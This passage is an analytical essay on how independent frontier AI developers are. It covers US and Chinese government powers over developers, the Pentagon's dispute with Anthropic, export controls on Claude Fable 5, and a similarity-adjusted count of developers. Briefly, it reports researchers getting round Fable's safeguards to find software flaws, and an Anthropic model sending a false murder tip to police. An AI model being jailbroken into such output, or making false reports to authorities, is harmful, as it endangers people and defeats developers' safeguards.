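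Hardware designers don't rely on separate designs to fail separately, as Knight and Leveson noted. They look for faults that could disable every copy of a system at once and change the designs to remove them. For AI developers, that would mean checking for shared testers, training data and reward methods one by one, since a low count of past joint failures is weak evidence about future ones.

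## Can one government direct several developers at once?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have different shareholders and train their own models, but all five must obey US law. A developer's jurisdiction is the state whose laws and orders apply to the developer, its staff and its data centres. A shared jurisdiction lets a few officials deliberately affect several developers, unlike a shared blind spot, which affects them by accident.

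### Fewer than two countries

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu groups frontier models by the nationality of the organisation that released them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 when calculated by country, which means the effective number of countries fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The HHI calculated by firm stayed near 500.

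The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released by July. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives 5,539 is 16 models from the first country, six from the second and one from a third. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 4,930 and raise the effective number to slightly more than two.

In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68. The effective number of countries for that year was between 2.4 and 2.5, depending on where the other 17 models came from. Two countries therefore dominate, but the fall to 1.8 may not last.

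The result is similar for developers near the frontier. Of the five within six months of the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, three were American and two Chinese. Of the ten within twelve months, six were American and four Chinese. Both splits give an effective number of 1.9. The two developers within three months were both American.

### Headquarters, data centres and chips

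These counts go by headquarters, which doesn't work well for Google DeepMind. Its head office is in London, but its parent company is Californian and most of Google's data centres are in the United States. If we count it as British, the effective number of countries at six months rises from 1.9 to 2.8. That would mislead readers for most purposes, because US officials can give orders to the parent, which owns the chips and controls the weights. But the British government can restrict what the staff in London do.

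Mistral has its head office in Paris and is building data centres in Europe, so the French government has more power over its managers and buildings than the US government does. But Mistral depends on Nvidia's chips, and US export rules can apply to those wherever Nvidia sells them, so the US government could stop Mistral from buying more. It would struggle to switch off the ones already in France. In any case, Mistral was more than 20 months behind in September, so it doesn't add a country to the six-month or twelve-month count.

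Counting by the location of data centres gives about the same result as counting by the nationality of the parent company, since American and Chinese developers do most of their computing at home. Counting by chip supply gives a number closer to one, because US export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors. Chinese developers can partly avoid this dependence by using Huawei's chips.

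The right count depends on how quickly a government wants to act. It can give a company's managers an order the same day or send police to a data centre, but cutting off new chips mainly affects what a developer can do a year or more later.

### What Washington can order

The US government has five main levers over AI developers.

| Lever | What the government can do | How a developer can resist |
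|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Offer or withhold contracts and set their terms | Refuse to sign and lose the business |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Make federal contractors stop using a developer's products in covered work | Sue, though the designation stays in force unless a court pauses it |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of other customers' and demand information | Argue in court that the order goes beyond the Act |
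| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Apply for a licence, negotiate or bring a limited legal challenge |
| Merger and investment review | Block or undo a deal | Fight a merger case in court; a foreign investor has much weaker rights |

The government could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Congress periodically renews, to claim a developer's computing capacity ahead of other customers. It is less clear that the Act could force a developer to retrain a model without its safeguards, because that would mean ordering a product the developer has never sold.

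Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a foreign engineer in California uses a controlled technology, US law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country. Congress also exempted these controls from the usual procedure for challenging agency decisions, so a developer contesting an order would mostly have to argue that it was unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers.

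The government can use merger and investment review only when there is a deal to review. But AI developers need a lot of money, and some of their largest investors are foreign. If officials objected to investments by the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, for example, they could affect OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at once.

### What Beijing can order

The Chinese government has similar powers, and developers have fewer ways to resist them.

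| Lever | What the government can do | How a developer can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and data law | Demand help with intelligence work; control the release of data to foreign courts and police | Mostly in private, if at all |
| Model registration | Require a security assessment and filing before a public launch | Revise the model and apply again |
| State shareholdings | Appoint a director or veto some decisions | Negotiate the terms before the state buys in |
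| Limits on travel | Keep important staff in the country | Very little |
| Limits on foreign sales | Require approval to export listed technology or sell a company abroad | Restructure the deal or abandon it |

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have also had to register many of them with the Cyberspace Administration, which can delay a launch. The government's control is strongest over services inside China, and it can't recall open weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

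A state can get a board seat with a very small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. By comparison, Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic and has no board seat.

There is less evidence of limits on travel, but according to press reports in 2025, some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. China has been more open about limiting the sale of AI companies to foreign buyers. In January 2026 its Ministry of Commerce said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

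Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and no Chinese AI developer has fought its government in court as publicly as Anthropic has fought the Pentagon. Chinese developers may still bargain with officials or delay compliance, and outsiders would rarely hear about it.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In early 2026 it wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, publicly told his staff to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He had reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national defence rather than as a danger to it.

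Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the narrower law bars Anthropic from contracts for military information systems, while the broader one could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review. No US company had publicly received this designation under these laws before.

The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic told the court that this requirement was inconsistent with calling the company a risk.

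Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| Date in 2026 | Narrower designation (federal court in California) | Wider designation (appeals court in Washington, DC) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Judge blocks the designation for now | |
| 8 April | | Court refuses to pause the designation |
| August | Judge rules the designation unlawful | |
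| 25 September | | Court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | Government opposes a rehearing |

The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them. The majority of the court in Washington attributed the wider designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

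They were also interpreting different laws. The wider law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that "otherwise manipulate" doesn't require malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority still thought the risk was real because Anthropic had trained the model and could send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

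The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, because they all train their models and send updates. If OpenAI or Google fell out with the Pentagon over a safeguard, the government could make much the same argument against them. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

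The government's case is that generals need to know their software will work in a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may turn down military business, but shouldn't become part of military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. That seems like a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, but the Pentagon could have done that without calling Anthropic a security risk. The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

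Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say petitions for rehearing are generally unlikely to succeed but think this one has a better chance than most. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can require its contractors to report where they use Claude and to stop using it for covered work.

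### The same demand, different answers

Other developers gave the Pentagon a different answer. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's February directive. It accepted lawful military use in general but said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI had reportedly already accepted any lawful use, and Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April.

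Some of their staff disagreed with this. On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former military leaders, civil liberties groups and several technology trade associations also filed supporting briefs that month. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

The developers made different decisions, and the government couldn't simply impose one answer on all of them. It didn't need to, because once OpenAI and xAI had agreed, the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal then no longer kept AI out of the uses the company objected to, except where OpenAI's limits also ruled them out.

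### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was faster and affected more people. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a smaller group of customers. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the government.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order, which barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

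Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) identifies the order as an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which tells a company it needs an export licence for a specific product. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. A similar letter about a new Gemini model could lock Google DeepMind's British researchers out of their own work, so DeepMind's London head office wouldn't protect Google.

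The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

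One official, however, told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and imposed the controls after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time without promising to withdraw it. If this is right, the controls were partly meant to punish Anthropic for hesitating.

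The episode also suggests that a stake in a rival doesn't always keep an investor quiet. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and had a lot to lose from bad news about Claude, but its researchers' findings still reached the government. However, Amazon also sells competing models.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but for those 18 days Anthropic needed it in practice.

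As well as restricting Anthropic's models, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI released the model on 9 July. For a short time, officials had a say in who could use the newest models from both of the leading developers. Although they gave Anthropic an order and only made a request of OpenAI, it is hard for a company to refuse a government that has just shut down a rival's product.

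### Six signatures

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five developers and Nvidia signed on 29 September, calls for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

The six signatures on the document are weak evidence that the government can direct all six companies. Signing required little of them and may have helped them avoid stricter laws. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the companies regulate themselves, and potentially one another, because Trump doesn't want new regulation. Companies with a common interest might well have agreed to such terms without pressure. A promise to delay their best models would have been stronger evidence of government control.

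The government became more forceful within three weeks. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that it was "not optional" for AI companies to report security incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen don't mention a law behind this demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

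The accord could also create a new tie between developers if they all choose the same auditor. An auditor's mistake could then affect several companies at once, as Irregular's did.

### One unit or several?

These events support two readings, each of which fits a different kind of state action. One is that the American developers are a single unit in a crisis, because one government can give them all the same order. The other is that they are separate, because they can refuse and go to court, and because courts, Congress and state governments can restrain the president.

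The first fits an order to stop. Anthropic complied with the Fable directive the same day, although it thought the government was wrong. The California judge took 17 days to block the narrower designation, which is quick by legal standards. If Anthropic had sued over Fable on 12 June and won as quickly, it would have got its ruling on 29 June, one day before the controls ended. The appeals court in Washington took 200 days to decide. A government that needs compliance for only two weeks can get it before the courts rule.

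Courts may also be less willing to intervene in a crisis. When the appeals court refused to pause the wider designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. But judges don't always defer to the government in a crisis. The California judge had blocked the narrower designation two weeks earlier.

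The second reading fits slower actions, such as blacklisting a company or changing the terms of its contracts. Anthropic lost much of its government work, but it kept its restrictions and won one of its two cases. While the other case was still open, it raised $81 billion from the public. It also made the Pentagon defend its reasons in public. A single merged developer might have given in without anyone outside knowing about the dispute.

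Having several developers protects people less when a government wants to use AI than when it wants to stop others from using it. Suppose a government wants a new surveillance tool, and each of five developers has an independent 70 percent chance of refusing to build it. The government needs only one to agree, so its chance of failing is about 17 percent, compared with 70 percent if there were one developer. Now suppose it wants to withdraw a model's capability from everyone, and each of the five has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single developer.

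In practice, developers' decisions aren't independent, because each developer can see what happens to the others. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, which may make the next developer less likely to refuse. Public support for refusing, or staff threatening to leave, could make a refusal more likely.

The courts matter more than the number of developers when the government wants a service. If five companies can lawfully refuse, one may still agree, but a law against mass surveillance would bind all five and the government. Having more developers can also help by giving more employees the chance to notice an illegal order and report it.

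### Does a second country restore independence?

A Chinese developer doesn't have to obey a US order to withdraw a model. While Fable 5 was unavailable, people could still use Chinese open-weight models, although none was as capable. A customer worried about losing access therefore benefits from having a developer in a second country, unless the customer's own government bans the foreign model.

Having developers in different countries makes it harder for one government to direct them all, but it helps much less against a government that wants to control its own citizens. A Chinese developer can't stop an American agency from using an American model for surveillance. The Chinese government also has more power over its developers than the American government has over Anthropic. Moonshot and Alibaba are independent of the White House, but they may not be independent of each other if the Chinese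 government gives them both an order.

If two rival states, such as the United States and China, both have powerful AI, neither can easily use it to dominate the other. This is an important protection against one government controlling the world. But the rivalry also gives each government a reason to push its own developers to go faster and to remove restrictions that limit military use.

In a race, strong governments may be useful. Getting ten developers to pause together would be hard, because each would worry that the other nine might continue. If the ten were split between two countries, and each government could stop its own developers, the two governments could agree on a pause instead. The ability to give several developers the same order is dangerous when a state wants to seize power, but in this case it would make the agreement easier to enforce.

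A developer in a third country with strong courts might offer some of the benefits without adding another superpower. Constantin (2026) says in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a dispute like Anthropic's couldn't happen in the same way in Europe. But France's Mistral would need a much better model before American customers could rely on it instead of Claude or ChatGPT, and it would probably have to train that model on chips that the US government could stop it from buying.

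## Can the ties be combined into one adjusted count?

The ordinary effective number treats any two developers as unrelated, even if one rents its machines from the other. Ecologists have had the same problem with species. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) gives the example of a meadow of ten grasses, which gets the same score on ecologists' most popular indices as a meadow of ten very different plants. Ecologists now correct for this with a formula that can also adjust a count of developers.

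### Giving partial credit

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, start with each species' share of the community and a table showing how similar each pair of species is, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For developers, let p_i be developer i's share and Z_ij the similarity between developers i and j. The order-2 version of their measure is

adjusted number = 1 / (the sum of p_i × Z_ij × p_j over every pair, in both directions, including each developer paired with itself)

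The adjusted number uses the average similarity between the developers of two random units in place of the chance that both units belong to the same developer. If the similarity between every two different developers is 0, only the squared shares remain in the sum, and the result is the ordinary effective number. If every similarity is 1, the sum and the result are both 1, however many developers there are.

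Accounting for similarity can change which of two groups looks more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold used counts of six butterfly species, three of them closely related, from the treetops and lower levels of a rainforest in Ecuador. The ordinary effective number of species was 3.7 in the treetops and 3.2 in the lower levels. With a similarity of 0.5 between the related species, the treetops fall to 2.4 and the lower levels to 2.8. The treetops fall more because most of the butterflies there belonged to the three related species.

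The formula is simpler for n equal developers that all have the same similarity, r. Of the n² ordered pairs, n match a developer with itself and count as 1, and the other n(n − 1) count as r. Dividing by n² gives the average similarity, and its reciprocal is

adjusted number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This matches the formula for language models with correlated errors. Survey researchers also use it to work out how many independent answers they have when people from the same household tend to agree. Five developers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or 1.67. Even weak ties, with a similarity of 0.1, reduce the count to 3.6.

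### Seven developers and three risks

The example below uses the five American developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) and two Chinese ones, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Each entry is a rough estimate of how likely it is that, if an event of a certain kind stops one developer or puts it under someone's control, the same will happen to the other.

The answer depends on the event, so each risk needs its own table. Leinster and Cobbold make a similar point about malaria parasites. Two strains can have almost identical genomes but differ in the small part that the immune system recognises, so someone studying immunity should compare only that part.

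With equal shares, the calculation for seven developers is short:

adjusted number = 49 / (7 + 2 × the sum of the entries for the 21 pairs)

For a shared owner, the event is an investor forcing a decision on a developer.

| Pair | Entry | Plausible range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | 0.10 | 0 to 0.25 | Google has a large stake and can set conditions on funding, but has no ordinary votes |
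| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.05 | 0 to 0.25 | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and others have invested in both, but none controls both |
| OpenAI and SpaceXAI | 0.05 | 0 to 0.20 | Nvidia, MGX and Sequoia have invested in both |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 0.05 | 0 to 0.20 | The same three investors |
| Google and SpaceXAI | 0.05 | 0 to 0.20 | Google owns part of SpaceX |
| Google and Meta | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | Large funds own shares in both, but the founders can outvote them |
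| Moonshot and DeepSeek | 0 | 0 to 0.30 | Much less is public about their owners |
| The other 14 pairs | 0 | 0 | Any shared investors probably have little say |

The entries add up to 0.35, so the adjusted number is 49 / 7.7, or 6.4.

The table for the loss of a supplier covers a data-centre company failing or withdrawing its machines. The entry for two developers can be calculated by taking the smaller of the shares of their computing that they get from each company, then adding these up across companies. If one developer gets 35 percent of its computing from Amazon and another gets 15 percent, Amazon adds 0.15 to their entry. The shares below are rounded guesses, based partly on the removal test and partly on contract values.

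| Developer | Assumed sources of computing, in percent |
|---|---|
| Google | Google 95, SpaceX 5 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX 100 |
| Meta | Meta 85, Google 5, Oracle 5, CoreWeave 5 |
| Anthropic | Amazon 35, SpaceX 35, Google 20, Microsoft 5, CoreWeave 5 |
| OpenAI | Oracle 40, Microsoft 35, Amazon 15, Google 5, CoreWeave 5 |

The rule then gives these entries.

| Pair | Entry | Plausible range | What they share |
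|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.50 | SpaceX |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.45 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic and Google | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Google and SpaceX |
| OpenAI and Meta | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic and Meta | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | Google and CoreWeave |
| Google and OpenAI | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | Google |
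| Google and Meta | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | Google |
| Google and SpaceXAI | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | SpaceX |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0 to 0.50 | A guess, without figures for either |
| The other 12 pairs | 0 | 0 | No shared supplier assumed |

The entries add up to 1.50, which gives an adjusted count of 4.9. Better data could change several entries. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026, so most of Amazon's 15 percent may be still to come. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google's and Amazon's filings include Anthropic's two largest arrangements only as part of bigger totals.

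The third event is a government ordering a developer to withdraw a model at once.

| Pairs | Entry | Plausible range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs of American developers | 0.90 | 0.50 to 1 | Anthropic complied with the Fable order the same day, and the others are under the same laws |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1 | Chinese courts offer little protection against the government |
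| Ten pairs with one American and one Chinese developer | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | Neither government can directly order the other's developers, but American rules affect China's chip supply, and the two governments might agree on an order |

These entries add up to 10.9, and the adjusted number is 1.7. If the list included only one of the Chinese developers, the adjusted number would be 1.4.

### How firm are the three numbers?

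The next table shows the lowest and highest counts, found by setting every entry to whichever end of its range lowers or raises the count. The last column replaces the equal shares with shares of computing power, using Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no estimates for Chinese developers, so I assumed 200,000 H100 equivalents for each.

| Risk | Equal shares | Lowest to highest | Shares of computing power |
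|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 7.0 | | 5.1 |
| Shared owner | 6.4 | 4.9 to 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Loss of a data-centre supplier | 4.9 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Order from a government | 1.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.2 |

The extremes are unlikely, because every entry would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even at the extremes, the highest number for a government order (2.6) is well below the lowest for either of the other risks. The ranges for owners and suppliers overlap, so the evidence is too weak to tell which of the two leaves more independent developers.

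The government number falls to 1.2 when we weight developers by computing power, because the two Chinese developers' combined share drops from 29 percent to 6 percent. Doubling their assumed computing power would raise the number only to 1.3. Equal shares seem better for judging whether anyone could expose a government's misconduct, while weighting by computing power seems better for judging who could keep training new models after an order.

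The supplier number also depends on what the supplier provides. Using the data-centre entries, the five American developers alone count as 3.3. Grouping their computing by chip designer instead gives a much lower number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's own TPUs make up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, and that Nvidia supplies most of the other hyperscalers' computing. OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia chips, while about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

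The same rule gives an adjusted count of 1.7 if we assume that Google's AI laboratory has the same mix of chips as the whole company, that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI use only Nvidia chips, and that Anthropic splits the rest of its computing evenly between Nvidia chips and TPUs. For TSMC, every entry is 1 and the adjusted count is also 1, though the danger in this case is slower than the one behind the 3.3.

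### Joining developers into groups

A simpler method is to choose a cut-off, join any two developers whose tie is at least that strong, and count the groups. This is easier to explain, and the result is always a whole number. Applied to the same three tables, it gives these counts.

| Join ties of at least | Shared owner | Data-centre supplier | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
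| 0.40 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The supplier count falls from seven to three when the cut-off moves from 0.40 to 0.20, and nothing about data centres favours either value. The method also links developers through chains of ties. At 0.30, OpenAI and SpaceXAI are in the same group because each has a tie to Anthropic, although the table lists no direct tie between them.

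Grouping works better for government orders because ties are strong within each country and weak between countries. The count is two for any cut-off above 0.10 and up to 0.90.

The adjusted number can test whether a group behaves like one developer. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) similarly calculates the diversity of each cluster of data and divides the cluster where it is higher. At a cut-off of 0.20, the supplier method puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in one group, but the four have an adjusted number of 2.7, so treating them as one developer discards too much. The five American developers have an adjusted number of only 1.1 for a government order, so we lose little by treating them as one.

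### Ties that run one way

If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease, Anthropic would lose machines and SpaceXAI would gain them. A table with a single entry for the pair doesn't show which company could harm the other. Leinster and Cobbold allow a table to have a different entry for each direction.

This doesn't help at order 2, because the formula adds the two directions together. An entry of 0.70 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and 0 the other way gives the same number as 0.35 in both directions. Readers have to look at the table itself to see which developer has power over the other.

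### Ties that change in a crisis

An entry based on normal times may be wrong when the count matters most. Suppose Anthropic runs short of money and gives Google enough votes to control it. The entry for that pair rises from 0.10 to 1, and the ownership number falls from 6.4 to 5.2. The entry for government orders may also depend on the situation. A value of 0.90 may be right for an urgent demand to withdraw a model, but 0.50 is probably closer for a long dispute over contract terms, where American developers have given different answers. Using 0.50 for the American pairs raises the government-orders number from 1.7 to 2.4.

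The adjusted number can rise when a developer is weakened. If SpaceX took back the machines Anthropic uses, the tie between them would become 0 and the supplier number would rise from 4.9 to 5.3, even though Anthropic would have lost about a third of its computing.

Similarly, removing Anthropic from the list raises the supplier number to 5.1, even though it leaves one fewer frontier developer. The number rises because the formula measures how unrelated the developers are on average, and Anthropic has stronger ties than the others. In a related result, Leinster and Meckes found that the shares that maximize a community's diversity sometimes leave out a species altogether. An increase in the adjusted number is therefore not always an improvement.

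### What a single figure hides

Anthropic's ties account for two-thirds of the total in the supplier table, but the final figure of 4.9 doesn't show this. A regulator who wanted to reduce the dependence would learn more from the entry for Anthropic and SpaceXAI than from that figure.

Combining the three risks would hide even more. Averaging the tables gives an adjusted count of 3.2, about half the count for a shared owner and almost twice the count for a government order. That average would mislead both someone choosing a backup supplier and someone worried about a coup.

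The adjusted number is also the wrong basis for calculating the chance that every developer fails. If five developers each have a 10 percent risk of failure, and a fifth of that risk comes from a common cause, all five fail about one time in 50. A similarity of 0.2 is a reasonable match for this case and gives an adjusted number of 2.8. But 2.8 independent developers would all fail only about one time in 600.

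### Are the entries too subjective?

The most obvious objection is that somebody has to make up the entries. Leinster and Cobbold accept this and call the 0.5 they used for related butterflies arbitrary. They reply that diversity depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it, and that ignoring similarity "throws away relevant information".

A plain head count has the same problem, because it is the same calculation with equal shares and every similarity between different developers set to 0. Leinster's later book, *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), calls such similarities "very crude". For developers, they imply that if OpenAI obeyed an order, we would learn nothing about whether Google would obey the same order.

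Zero is probably a good estimate for most of the ownership pairs. But the head count is accurate only if the entries are almost exactly zero. Even entries of 0.10 between developers in the same country, with 0 between countries, would reduce the count from seven to 5.3.
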